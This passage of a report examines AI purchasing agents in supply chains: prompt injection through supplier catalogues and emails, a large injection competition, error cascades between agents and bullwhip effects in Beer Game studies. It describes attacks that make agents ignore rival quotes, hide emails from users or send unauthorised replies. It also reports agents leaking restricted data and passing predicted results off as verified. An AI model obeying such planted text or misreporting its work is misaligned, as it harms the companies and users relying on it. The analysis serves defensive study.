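Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which resisted most manipulation in the simulated market but failed every time in the shoe shop. The wording of the attacks and the way each system presented sellers' text to the model probably explain much of the difference. A model's good score in one test therefore does not show that a vendor's agent built on that model is safe.

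Suppliers can also cheat by delivering less than they charge for, without planting text or making a false claim in a catalogue. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had agents run a simulated business for a year, with fraudulent suppliers among the honest ones. One kind of fraudulent supplier bargained normally and charged for the full order but scheduled only part of it for delivery. In one run, GPT-5.5 placed 17 orders with such suppliers. No message showed the ordered and delivered quantities side by side, and the agent never compared its orders with the stock in the warehouse. Claude Opus 4.6 asked one of these suppliers for a quotation once and never ordered from it, though this may have been luck. A routine comparison of orders with goods received would have caught the fraud, which a filter for suspicious text would have missed.

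### Forty overpriced orders

An agent's small orders can add up to a substantial loss. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a hypothetical manufacturer whose agent reorders consumables by itself, up to 50,000 rupees an order. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotations as unavailable. The agent obeys, so that vendor appears to be the only choice, and the agent places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

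The book gives no total, but the cap sets an upper limit. Forty orders at 50,000 rupees cost 2,000,000 rupees. At market prices the same goods would have cost 2,000,000 ÷ 1.2, or about 1,667,000 rupees, so the manufacturer overpays by at most about 333,000 rupees. (Taking 20% of 2,000,000 would give 400,000, which is too high because the 20% applies to the market price.) In general, if an agent places n orders at a cap of c, each at a fraction m above the market price, the overpayment is:

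n × c × m / (1 + m)

At the same markup, the pump manufacturer would overpay by about $67,000 on 40 orders at its $10,000 limit, without anyone having approved any of them.

A higher markup would cost more per order but be easier to notice. At double the market price, the invented manufacturer would lose up to 1,000,000 rupees. It could lose the full 2,000,000 if the goods never arrived. The cap limits each order but not the number of orders, so the time between reviews matters as much as the cap. With about ten orders a week, a weekly review could limit the overpayment to about 83,000 rupees.

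Darapaneni and colleagues ask readers to consider a cap of 10,000 rupees per order and a daily review. At two orders a day, the company would overpay by at most about 3,300 rupees before the first review. However, if the company still needed the same quantity of goods, the agent might split its purchases into more orders, so the company would also need a cap on total spending. The reviewer would have to compare prices with an independent source, since the agent's own records would show that the rival had nothing to offer.

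A clerk could fall for a misleading catalogue too. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a clerk who misreads a page makes one bad order, while an agent makes every order the page influences until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. Clerks can also repeat a mistake for weeks, but a clerk would probably wonder why a familiar supplier had been unavailable 40 times in a row.

### How often planted instructions work

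The largest of these tests was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI labs and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each contestant controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. An attempt succeeded if the text caused a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the text had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the user's summary.

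The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Attacks on agents that called business tools, the group most like an ordering agent, succeeded in 4.82% of attempts, compared with 2.51% for coding agents.

Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as upper bounds for single-turn attacks. Contestants could see the conversation, knew which action they had to cause and got immediate feedback. A dishonest motor supplier would know much less about the manufacturer's agent.

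An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 39% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted. But an attacker who finds a weakness once can reuse it. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

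Newer models may resist attacks better. The researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that drop may be because contestants designed some of the attacks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models are now out of date, as are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, so none of these rates is a reliable estimate of how often an agent bought today would fail.

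### Whether prompt injection can be solved

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that no fixed rule can stop every such attack without also blocking legitimate requests. Many defences try to separate instructions from data, but an attack may contain no instruction. Suppose the motor maker's email contains a claim that the manufacturer's purchasing manager has approved a higher price. The agent should pay only if the claim is true, but the email would look the same either way. A system that ignored all claims in outside messages would prevent this fraud but also reject genuine approvals.

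Their experiments support part of the argument. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which in one version falsely claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply. Two programs designed to detect prompt injection could barely distinguish the versions, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection 1. Training a model to resist injection did not help. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim, and a version trained against injection did so for 88.2%. Both models also replied to about half or more of the emails without the claim, so they had a more general problem staying within the user's request.

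In another test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian attacked an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of a fixed set of attacks. When they adapted the attacks to make the requested action seem appropriate, 96.7% succeeded. A model may therefore score well on a fixed test mainly because it recognises familiar attacks.

A company may be able to make injection manageable without making the model immune. The wide gap between models in the competition suggests that training can help a good deal, even though it worked badly in the email experiment. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designs that keep outside text from controlling which actions an agent takes. For example, one part of a system could extract the price and delivery date from each quotation, and ordinary code could compare the offers. A planted instruction to ignore a rival would not affect that comparison, but a false delivery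 date still would.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's informal argument assumes that the agent lacks the evidence to check a claim when it has to decide. An email assistant often lacks that evidence, but an ordering agent can look up last month's price, ask the purchasing system whether a manager approved an increase, and compare a delivery with the order. It still cannot check some claims, such as a new supplier's promise about stock, and for those the manufacturer has to rely on limits to the agent's permissions and network access.

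## How a confident error passes from one agent to the next

A supplier's promise can be wrong even when nobody is lying. Suppose a planner at the bearing maker writes that a batch will "probably ship in three weeks if the steel arrives on time". The motor maker's agent needs a date to plan production, so it enters one three weeks away. It uses that date to work out when the motors will be delivered, and puts the delivery date in a quotation. The quotation has no field for how certain the date is, so it doesn't show that the date is based on a guess and depends on the steel arriving on time. The pump manufacturer's ordering agent then plans around the date as if it were firm.

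An agent can also treat another agent's guess as fact. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe a case from a public collection of agent records. An agent assigned to test a software repair reported that a library still needed installing, and included the output it expected from the test. The planning agent treated this prediction as a real result and declared the repair verified. Ma and colleagues had an auditing agent examine 100 such records from seven agent frameworks. It reported 29 problems, including a recurring pattern in which one agent expressed doubt or made an error and the next agent treated the claim as established fact.

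A confident error that passes from one agent to the next is a kind of cascading failure, in which a failure in one part causes failures in the parts that depend on it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) says that agents may also reinforce one another's errors when they are supposed to judge independently. Testing each agent separately would therefore miss part of the risk.

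### A simple model of errors along a chain

A short calculation shows how much depends on later agents correcting what they receive. Let x(k) be the chance that the work is wrong after step k. At each step, an agent corrects a share c of the errors it inherits and introduces an error into correct work at a rate e. Then:

x(k+1) = (1 − c)x(k) + e(1 − x(k))

The first term is the chance that the work was already wrong and stayed wrong, and the second is the chance that it was right until this agent spoiled it. If the work starts out correct and e is 2%, the chance of an error grows as follows:

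| Share of inherited errors corrected (c) | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | In a very long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 7.8% | 9.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.9% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.8% |

The last column is e/(c + e), the level at which new errors and corrections balance. Five steps are hardly worse than three with 50% correction, but with 10%, every extra agent still adds noticeable risk. More careful agents help about as much as better checking. At 10% correction, halving e to 1% lowers the five-step figure from 7.9% to 4.0%.

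The model counts a delivery date that is off by one day the same as one off by two months, although perhaps only the second would stop a factory. It assumes that all agents are equally careful and all errors equally easy to spot, but an error that has survived three checks is probably harder to notice than a new one. It also doesn't account for the possibility that agents built on the same AI model may overlook the same mistakes. Finally, it describes a single line of agents, while real agents often read messages from several others or send work back.

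### How the shape of the network matters

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use an equation of the same form to follow one false claim through a network:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))f_i(t)

Here s_i(t) is the chance that agent i relies on the claim in round t, and δ plays the part of c. The constant e gives way to f_i(t), which depends on the agents whose messages agent i reads:

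f_i(t) = 1 − the product of (1 − βs_j(t)) over every such agent j

β is the chance that one message from an agent that relies on the claim leads the reader to rely on it too. When Xie and colleagues fitted the equation to five agents that all read one another, β came out at 0.37. An agent in that group that read three others, all relying on the claim, would have a 1 − 0.63³, or 75%, chance of adopting it in a single round. Repetition therefore makes up for weak persuasion, even if all three colleagues got the claim from the same place.

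Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign from this equation, which they call a heuristic. A rare error tends to grow if βρ(A) is greater than δ, where ρ(A), the spectral radius of the table of who reads whom, measures how strongly messages can circulate. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another, 2 for a coordinator exchanging messages with four workers, and 0 for a chain in which messages go only one way. The rule therefore never predicts growth in a one-way chain, however persuasive the messages are. But an error can still travel from one end of such a chain to the other, so the rule is of little use for a delivery date passed along from the bearing maker to the pump manufacturer.

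One study tested six popular frameworks for running teams of three or four agents. The first agent's instructions included one false claim, a plausible but outdated notice that some data had moved. In five frameworks every agent ended up relying on the claim, and in the sixth 89% did. Some teams included a reviewer, but it did not reliably stop the claim.

In the two frameworks built around a coordinator, a false claim that started with the coordinator spread to the whole team every time. When it started with a worker, the rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because the workers heard from each other mainly through the coordinator. C.H. Robinson's freight agents also have a coordinating program above them, so an error in that program could do far more damage than an error in one agent that books appointments.

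The wording of a claim mattered too. When Xie and colleagues inserted the bare false claim into an ordinary message, it rarely affected the team's final result, though with one framework it did so in 46.7% of maths problems. When they presented the same kind of claim in official language, such as "per company policy", it corrupted 85% to 100% of final results in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth. They designed this as an attack, but an honest mistake in a quotation or a stock report also comes in official-looking form, so agents may accept it just as readily.

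Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work proceeds, but their evidence for this is weaker. They counted the rounds of work an error had affected before somebody intervened. The count rose from 1.0 to 3.9 when they delayed the intervention from step 2 to step 6, but it would have risen even if late corrections worked just as well as early ones.

### An error in one agent or in what they all read

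*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares an error that reaches one agent with an error in material that several agents share. The agents used Qwen models with 9, 14 and 122 billion weights to answer questions that require facts from several documents. They worked in six arrangements, including a simple sequence, a vote, a debate and a network in which they shared messages widely.

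A factual error in the shared material lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six arrangements. For example, the accuracy of the message-sharing network fell from 38% to 8% with the 14-billion-weight model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared material was wrong.

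In a company, the shared material might be the stock database. If one agent misreads the number of motors in stock, another agent may notice the mismatch. But if the database is wrong, every agent that consults it will get the same wrong number, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

Yu and colleagues also built a method, REPA, to predict how far an error will travel by measuring the agents one at a time. They run the same task twice, with and without a planted error, and compare the messages. For each agent, REPA estimates two things: how changes in the source and in earlier messages alter the agent's input, and how a change in the input alters its output. In matrix form:

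input change = A × changes in the source and earlier outputs

output change = M × input change

Each change has four parts, covering factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. To predict the change at the end of the workflow, REPA multiplies the effects along each route and adds the results. With only one kind of error, if one agent passes on 80% of a change and the next passes on half of what it receives, 40% gets through. If the error can reach the last agent by two such routes, the estimate doubles to 80%.

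REPA predicted the order of the test conditions well. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured order, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a method that skipped the individual agents and related the planted error directly to the final output. REPA predicted the size of the changes only slightly better than that method, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26. The AI judge that measured the changes was given information about the planted error and told to disregard it, but this information may have influenced its scores. On a wider benchmark of ten sets of questions, the ranking correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

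The same approach helped to find where a fault began. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and tried to identify it from the messages. Choosing the agent that had changed most was right only 43% of the time, because agents further along also changed when they received bad input. A version of REPA that subtracted these inherited effects was right 77% of the time. Staff investigating a wrong order could similarly blame the ordering agent for a figure it had only received.

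### Where later agents stop an error

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors tended to shrink as work passed along a chain of agents. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, and wrote an improved answer. The questions covered ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. A scoring system split every answer into claims and rated them from 0 (fully supported by the evidence) to 1 (unsupported).

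In the three-agent chains, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy did not improve, though. It slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues explain the difference by tracking what happened to individual claims between one agent and the next:

| What the next agent did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
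| Repeated a false claim | 21.3% |
| Made a false claim weaker or less risky | 19.4% |
| Deleted a claim | 11.4% |
| Made a false claim worse | 7.3% |
| Spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| Changed a claim's meaning in another way | 1.6% |

Agents corrected or weakened more than half of the claims and worsened few. But they also removed correct details, which leaves fewer things that can be wrong but makes the answer less useful. If an agent cut the condition about steel from the bearing maker's message, the message would contain fewer doubtful claims, but the remaining date would be more misleading.

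The experiment also doesn't show whether the last agent improved because it saw earlier answers or because it was a different model. The averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek second and LLaMA last, so the choice of model alone might have explained the improvement. A smaller comparison of different orders helps separate the two explanations. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, well below the 0.42 or so that GPT-5.3 scored when it went first. Chains that ended with LLaMA did better still, at 0.263 and 0.271. Both the earlier answers and the choice of final model therefore seem to matter.

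These agents had an advantage over an ordering agent because their training covered subjects such as photosynthesis in depth, so they could recognise false statements about them. An ordering agent's training does not include when a particular batch of bearings will ship. Access to evidence seems to help more than another agent's opinion. In two comparisons, a single agent that could look up documents reached an accuracy of about 0.80 to 0.82, above the three-agent chain's 0.769.

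Ma and colleagues came closer to ordinary business with five simulated workplaces, which they ran 1,158 times using ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.3 and Llama 3.3 70B. No run depended on prompt injection. In one workplace, agents summarised a sales discussion, updated the customer database and a sales forecast, and wrote to the customer about a discount. In one run, a finance manager was personally inclined to support 18% off, but the pricing committee had not approved it. A summary left out that limitation, the database recorded the request as reviewed, and the email told the customer that the discount was approved.

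The uncertainty usually disappeared before the reported decision changed. Of the first 146 summaries, 137 misstated the standing of the information, such as whether it was confirmed or just one person's view, but only 3 misstated the decision. The decision was wrong in the database in 43 of 150 runs. This error most often began in the database's status field, perhaps because such a field has no room for "one manager is in favour".

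Later steps caught 60 of the 96 cases in which wrong information appeared during a handoff. The final email to the customer was wrong in 38 of 150 runs, or 25%. The number of wrong emails ranged from 1 in 15 runs with Grok 4.3 to 9 in 15 with DeepSeek V3.2.

In another workplace, an assistant asked a specialist agent for information on behalf of an employee who was entitled to see only some of it. The specialist could have checked what the employee was allowed to see, but did not in any of the 90 runs. It disclosed restricted information 73 times, and the assistant passed it on 70 times. The information was true, so the failure was a leak and not a factual error. It probably spread so easily because nothing in the answer looked wrong and the request did not include the employee's permissions.

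A contract-review workplace had the opposite result. It sent the contract to a reviewer without the necessary policy documents in 149 of 240 runs, but only 6 of those runs went on to fail at every later stage up to approval. Reporting only one of these numbers would either exaggerate how badly the workflow performed or hide how often it went wrong.

Ma and colleagues then had agents repair each workflow, and reran it 20 times with one fixed set-up. The original failure did not recur in four workplaces. For example, the assistant's workflow now sent the employee's permissions with each request, so ordinary software could check them. The discount workflow still misinformed the customer in 3 of 20 runs (15%). With so few runs, that is not clearly better than the original 25%.

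Xie and colleagues also tested ways to stop an error. Asking each agent to review its own work prevented a false claim in official language from corrupting the result in at most 19% of runs in any of the three frameworks they tried. They also tested a separate program that split every message into claims, compared them with facts it had already confirmed, and sent contradictory ones back for correction. It kept the final result free of the error in 89% to 94% of runs on average, depending on how strictly it checked. When the program could detect false claims but not block them, the figure dropped to about 3%, roughly the same as with no protection. The program could consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built, but a company would struggle to build one that covered a new supplier's stock.

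### Why the results differ

A single planted error spread through nearly every team in one study and lowered accuracy by a few points in another, largely because the agents had different information. Xie and colleagues' agents apparently had nothing to contradict the notice about moved data. When Yu and colleagues misled one agent, other agents could still work from the correct text. The studies also used different measures. Xie and colleagues counted agents that relied on the claim, while Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers, and an agent can be wrong about something that does not affect the answer.

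All four studies used laboratory tasks: data analysis, maths problems, encyclopaedia questions and simulated office work. Even the public records that Ma and colleagues audited came from benchmark tasks. None of the studies followed an order for goods through the agents of several real companies, so their percentages do not estimate how often a wrong delivery date will reach a factory. There is no good basis yet for choosing between 10% and 50% as the value of c in a real supply chain. A company could get better evidence by comparing the dates and conditions in suppliers' original messages with what its agents later entered.

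Companies also have checks that these experiments mostly lacked. For example, a missed delivery shows that the date was wrong, whatever the agents believe. But this check may come weeks after the error, when other agents have already hired trucks and scheduled staff.

### When the agents belong to different companies

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues explained, in their report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, why errors become harder to control when agents work across company boundaries. They distinguish three tiers of governance by the minimum set of rules that all the agents share. These have nothing to do with tiers of suppliers. Applied to the pump manufacturer, they might look like this:

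| Governance | Shared rules | Example | Who can act on an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | The manufacturer's stock, ordering and invoice agents | The manufacturer, at any step |
| Federated | Several organisations accept common rules | The ordering agent and the motor maker's sales agent on a trading platform | Each company for its own agent, and the platform as far as its rules allow |
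| Open | No central authority | The ordering agent and unknown sellers' agents that it finds online | Each company for its own agent |

Under singular governance, the manufacturer can read all the messages, add a check between two agents or stop the whole system. It can no longer do this across the whole system once another company's agent takes part. Reid and colleagues argue that control then depends more on shared agreements, public infrastructure and collective action, and that some failures arise from interactions no single organisation can control.

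No company can inspect or stop the whole supply chain. Suppose the motors arrive six weeks late. The manufacturer can trace the wrong date to the motor maker's quotation, but it needs the motor maker's records to learn that the date depended on bearings. It would then need the bearing maker's records to find the lost condition about steel, but it has no contract with that company. The manufacturer can pause its own ordering agent, but the motor maker's agent may keep quoting other customers dates based on the same mistake.

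Reid and colleagues add that agents from different organisations can have conflicting incentives, which creates new ways to fail. A motor maker that passes on every doubt about its bearings may lose the order to a competitor that quotes a firm date. Conflicting interests can also help, since a buyer has more reason to question a seller's date than to question a figure from its own warehouse. This works only if the buyer can check the date against something, such as the seller's record of late deliveries.

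The laboratory methods for tracing and stopping errors all assume that one organization controls all the agents. The program that Xie and colleagues built has to read every message and block some of them, and REPA needs to observe the same workflow with and without an error. The manufacturer could use either method among its own agents. To use either along the whole chain, it would need the motor maker and the bearing maker to give it access to their agents' messages, including those about prices and other customers.

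## Ordering agents and swings in multi-tier supply of goods

Companies in a supply chain can place badly wrong orders even if no agent passes on a false statement. An order contains a quantity but usually no reason for it. A supplier that receives an unusually large order has to guess whether demand has risen, the customer is building up stock or the customer's agent has miscalculated. If the supplier guesses wrong, its own orders will be wrong.

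### The Beer Game and the bullwhip ratio

Researchers often study this problem with the Beer Game, in which each of the four firms places a weekly order without seeing the others' stock. In the version Long and colleagues used, a firm pays 0.50 a week for each case of beer in stock and 1.00 for each case it owes its customer.

Deliveries take weeks, and human players often forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received, known as the supply line. They run short, order again, and later receive everything at once. Orders then swing more widely at each step from the retailer up to the factory, which is the bullwhip effect. The usual measure is the bullwhip ratio:

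bullwhip ratio = variance of a firm's orders ÷ variance of customer demand

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A ratio above 1 means that the firm's orders swing more than customers' purchases do.

The effect can arise without delays or forgetfulness. In this invented example, each firm wants to hold one week's stock and expects next week's demand to equal the latest order it received. Customers buy 102 cases in week 2 and 100 in every other week. The retailer replaces those 102 cases and orders 2 more, because it now wants 102 in stock. In week 3 sales return to 100, so the retailer has 2 cases too many and orders 98. The other firms apply the same rule to the orders they receive.

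| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Bullwhip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 102 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| Retailer orders | 100 | 104 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5.8 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 108 | 92 | 102 | 100 | 100 | 39 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 116 | 76 | 112 | 98 | 100 | 294 |
| Factory brews | 100 | 132 | 36 | 148 | 84 | 102 | 2,305 |

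Two extra cases at the shop make the factory's output swing between 36 and 148. The ratios are so large partly because they divide by the variance of customer demand, which was very small.

### Agents against student teams

Long and colleagues compared AI agents with teams of Georgia Tech students in a 20-week game. Customers bought 4 cases a week at first and 8 a week from week 5. The student teams had an average total cost of 3,207. The best set-up of AI agents had a total cost of 652, or 80% less. It combined a small reasoning model with a spending cap and a coordinating program that shared customer demand with every firm. The model is Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but Qwen2.5 3B in its results table, so it is unclear which one achieved this.

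Most student teams had lower costs than the student average, because four of the 11 had costs above 4,700. The median team's cost was 1,735 and the best team's was 695.5. The best AI set-up's cost was 62% below the median team's and only 6% below the best team's. Long and colleagues left out a twelfth team, whose cost reached 208,920. GPT-5 mini, without a cap or shared data, averaged 2,142, which is 33% below the student average, but seven of the 11 teams did better.

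The choice of model affected costs the most. With GPT-4o mini, an older model, costs came to 7,093, more than three times as much as with GPT-5 mini. Sharing the current customer demand with every firm lowered costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. A five-week demand history with an analysis of its fluctuations helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone.

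### Agent bullwhip

A model with a low average cost can still have a few very expensive runs. Long and colleagues repeated a 25-week game 30 times for each model, keeping customer demand and instructions the same. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost 8,644, more than twice the model's average.

They call the underlying problem agent bullwhip. The ordinary bullwhip ratio measures how much a firm's orders vary from week to week within one game. Agent bullwhip concerns how much a firm's order in a particular week varies between repeated games:

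amplification in week t = variance between runs of firm k's order ÷ variance between runs of its customer's order

Agent bullwhip occurs when this figure is above 1, or when the variance of one firm's orders between runs grows from week to week. Both happened with Qwen-3 4B. In week 15 the retailer ordered almost the same amount in every run, while orders varied more at the wholesaler and more still at the distributor and factory. A small difference in an early order changes a firm's stock and later deliveries, so the agents then face different conditions in each run and their orders diverge further. Orders still diverged between runs when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand could not have been the cause.

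Long and colleagues also used a simplified mathematical model to show how such differences build up. Each firm aims for a stock, including goods on the way, of θ times its forecast for one week, and gives the latest order a weight of λ when it updates the forecast. The swings that begin with customer demand then grow, per firm, by a factor of at least:

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

In the example with 102 cases, θ and λ are both 1, so Γ is 5. A steadier forecast, with λ at 0.2, lowers Γ to about 1.44. But suppose each agent also makes random errors in its stock target, with variance σ². Even if customer demand is identical in every run, the variance between runs of the k-th firm's orders is then at least:

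2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(k−1))

With Γ at 1.44, that comes to 2σ² for the retailer and about 15σ² for the factory. Steadier forecasts therefore help considerably with swings in demand, but the agents' own errors still accumulate from tier to tier. The mathematical model allows negative orders and assumes the agents' errors are independent, so it is better for explaining the pattern than for predicting its size.

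### Voting, order caps and further training

People often deal with erratic answers by asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, and the runs still varied widely. They conclude that the model has no stable rule for managing stock and makes systematic errors, such as overreacting to a backlog or neglecting the supply line. The most common answer to the same situation must also have varied, because every run began from the same position with the same demand and would otherwise have been identical.

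It worked better to cap each firm's total spending at twice the total customer demand, which stopped agents that had run short from placing enormous orders. Long and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 4B further by having it play simulated games and reinforcing the decisions that led to lower costs than in comparable games. The table shows the results over 30 runs of 25 weeks.

| Agents | Average cost | Standard deviation, % of average | Worst run |
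|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with the cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The cap was easy to set because the researchers knew how much customers would buy, which a real company would have to estimate. If the pump manufacturer capped its agent at twice normal demand, the cap would block an order for six times too many motors, but it would also block a justified order after a large sale. A person could approve such exceptions. A cap set too high would hardly protect the company.

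Further training gave the lowest costs, and no firm ordered as many as 100 cases in any week. But this training used experience and costs from all four positions to produce one shared model. When each firm instead had a separate model trained on its own costs, the agents did worse than with no extra training. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback about the whole system. However, the most successful shared training also scored each decision by the individual firm's costs, so pooling the firms' experience may matter more than a common goal. In either case, the pump manufacturer, the motor maker and the bearing maker would have to pool data they probably regard as confidential.

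### Batches, failed calls and reruns

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) adapted a classroom factory game into a supply chain of four companies: a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. Customers wanted 12 units, give or take 3, in each of 12 periods. No company could order more than 60 units at once or spend more cash than it had, and a company lost any sale it could not fill. Amar tested three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, with three sets of customer demand. Each model played with and without a fire that destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three periods.

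All three models amplified swings in demand. Their average bullwhip ratios ranged from 7 to 25 at the retailer and from 13 to 179 at the supplier. The ratio stayed at about 1 for a simple program that ordered exactly what its customer had ordered, except at the supplier during the fire. A textbook formula that aims for a target stock also did badly, with ratios of 6 to 7 at the retailer and 41 to 120 at the supplier. DeepSeek was worse than the formula at every company, but GLM was often close to it or better.

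The main cause of the swings was batching, or ordering a lot at once and then nothing for a while. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions. In one typical game, Luna's retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. It could have bought the same total by ordering 10 or 11 units every period. Batching makes sense when each order has a fixed cost, but this game had none. The swings hardly affected customers, since every model filled at least 94% of customer demand in every game, but suppliers had to cope with them.

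In the first round of tests, Amar's program recorded each failed request to a model as an order of zero and a broken rule. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions and 8 of Luna's. Luna had exceeded a limit on requests per minute, while DeepSeek's answers had been cut off at a length limit. Amar corrected the records and reran both models with a higher length limit, but DeepSeek still failed seven times because it used the whole allowance on hidden reasoning and never gave an order. A company's purchasing software could also treat a failed request as a decision to buy nothing.

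The reruns also showed that a single game proves little. In the games with the fire, Luna had no failed requests in either round, and Amar used the same customer demand both times. Even so, the supplier's ratio in one game rose 17-fold between rounds, from 8.0 to 134.2. The fire made almost no difference to the factory's swings in the first round but made them about six times larger in the second. This variation between rounds looks like agent bullwhip in a different game with different models.

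Amar describes the work as a pilot. It used one prompt, little reasoning effort and three sets of demand, so it cannot show how a particular model responds to a fire. At every company in both rounds, DeepSeek and Luna amplified demand more than the program that copied its customer's orders, so that finding is firmer.

### Orders after a typhoon warning

Joo, Cheon and Lee tested larger and more recent models in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026). In their version of the Beer Game, a port lies between an overseas factory and an importer, which supplies a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11, all four companies receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. Any closure starts on day 17 and lasts three days. The probabilities are accurate, so a warning isn't wrong just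 because the port stays open.

The warning lowered the average cost by about 1% at best, when an ordinary formula raised only the importer's stock target, by half the expected shortage. Average costs rose for every AI model.

| Model | Cost above the ordinary formula in normal weather | Extra units ordered when the typhoon approached | Rise in expected cost caused by the warning | Share of the supply line taken into account |
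|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | 12.5 | about 3% | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | 25.7 | about 4% | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 46.8 | about 7% | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 33.1 | about 16% | 27% at most |

For comparison, a formula that added the full expected shortage to the importer's target ordered 14 extra units along the whole line. The cost increases for Terra and Sol are small enough to be due to chance, but Opus and Sonnet had higher costs with the warning in all ten sets of customer demand. False alarms caused 44% to 90% of the loss, depending on the model.

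Sonnet lost the most, although Opus ordered more extra stock. Sonnet's wholesaler kept ordering from the importer before and during the port closure, which drained the importer's stock. When the typhoon approached and the port closed, the warning tripled the importer's backlog. Sonnet's agents also largely ignored goods already on the way, as people do. An earlier experiment estimated that human players take about 34% of such goods into account.

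Joo and colleagues recommend that companies check whether an agent orders less when more goods are on the way, and that they test it on false alarms as well as real disruptions. The researchers used one prompt and low reasoning effort, so other settings might give better results. The warnings in the experiment were honest, but most of the extra orders came before the update on day 15, so a forged warning with the same wording would presumably have produced the same early orders.

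### Agents compared with human players

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* that agents' orders varied much less than people's. They ran the Beer Game with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and compared the results with those of human experiments at two universities. The average variance of orders was 29 to 58 for the agents, against 1,148 and 8,434 for the two human groups.

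The medians were much closer, at 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 and 31 for the two human groups. A few human players apparently placed enormous orders, which raised the human averages. The typical agent was therefore only somewhat steadier than the typical person, and GPT-4.1's median was higher than one human group's. The agents still produced a bullwhip effect, even though they knew the range of customer demand and that it would not change over time.

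Replacing one firm's agent with a more capable model did not reliably help. When Jiang and colleagues used a stronger model for only the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer, that firm's costs fell but the four firms' total cost rose. Upgrading only the retailer helped moderately, and upgrading all four firms helped more. Sharing every firm's stock and backlog with the others reduced the swings in all of these arrangements.

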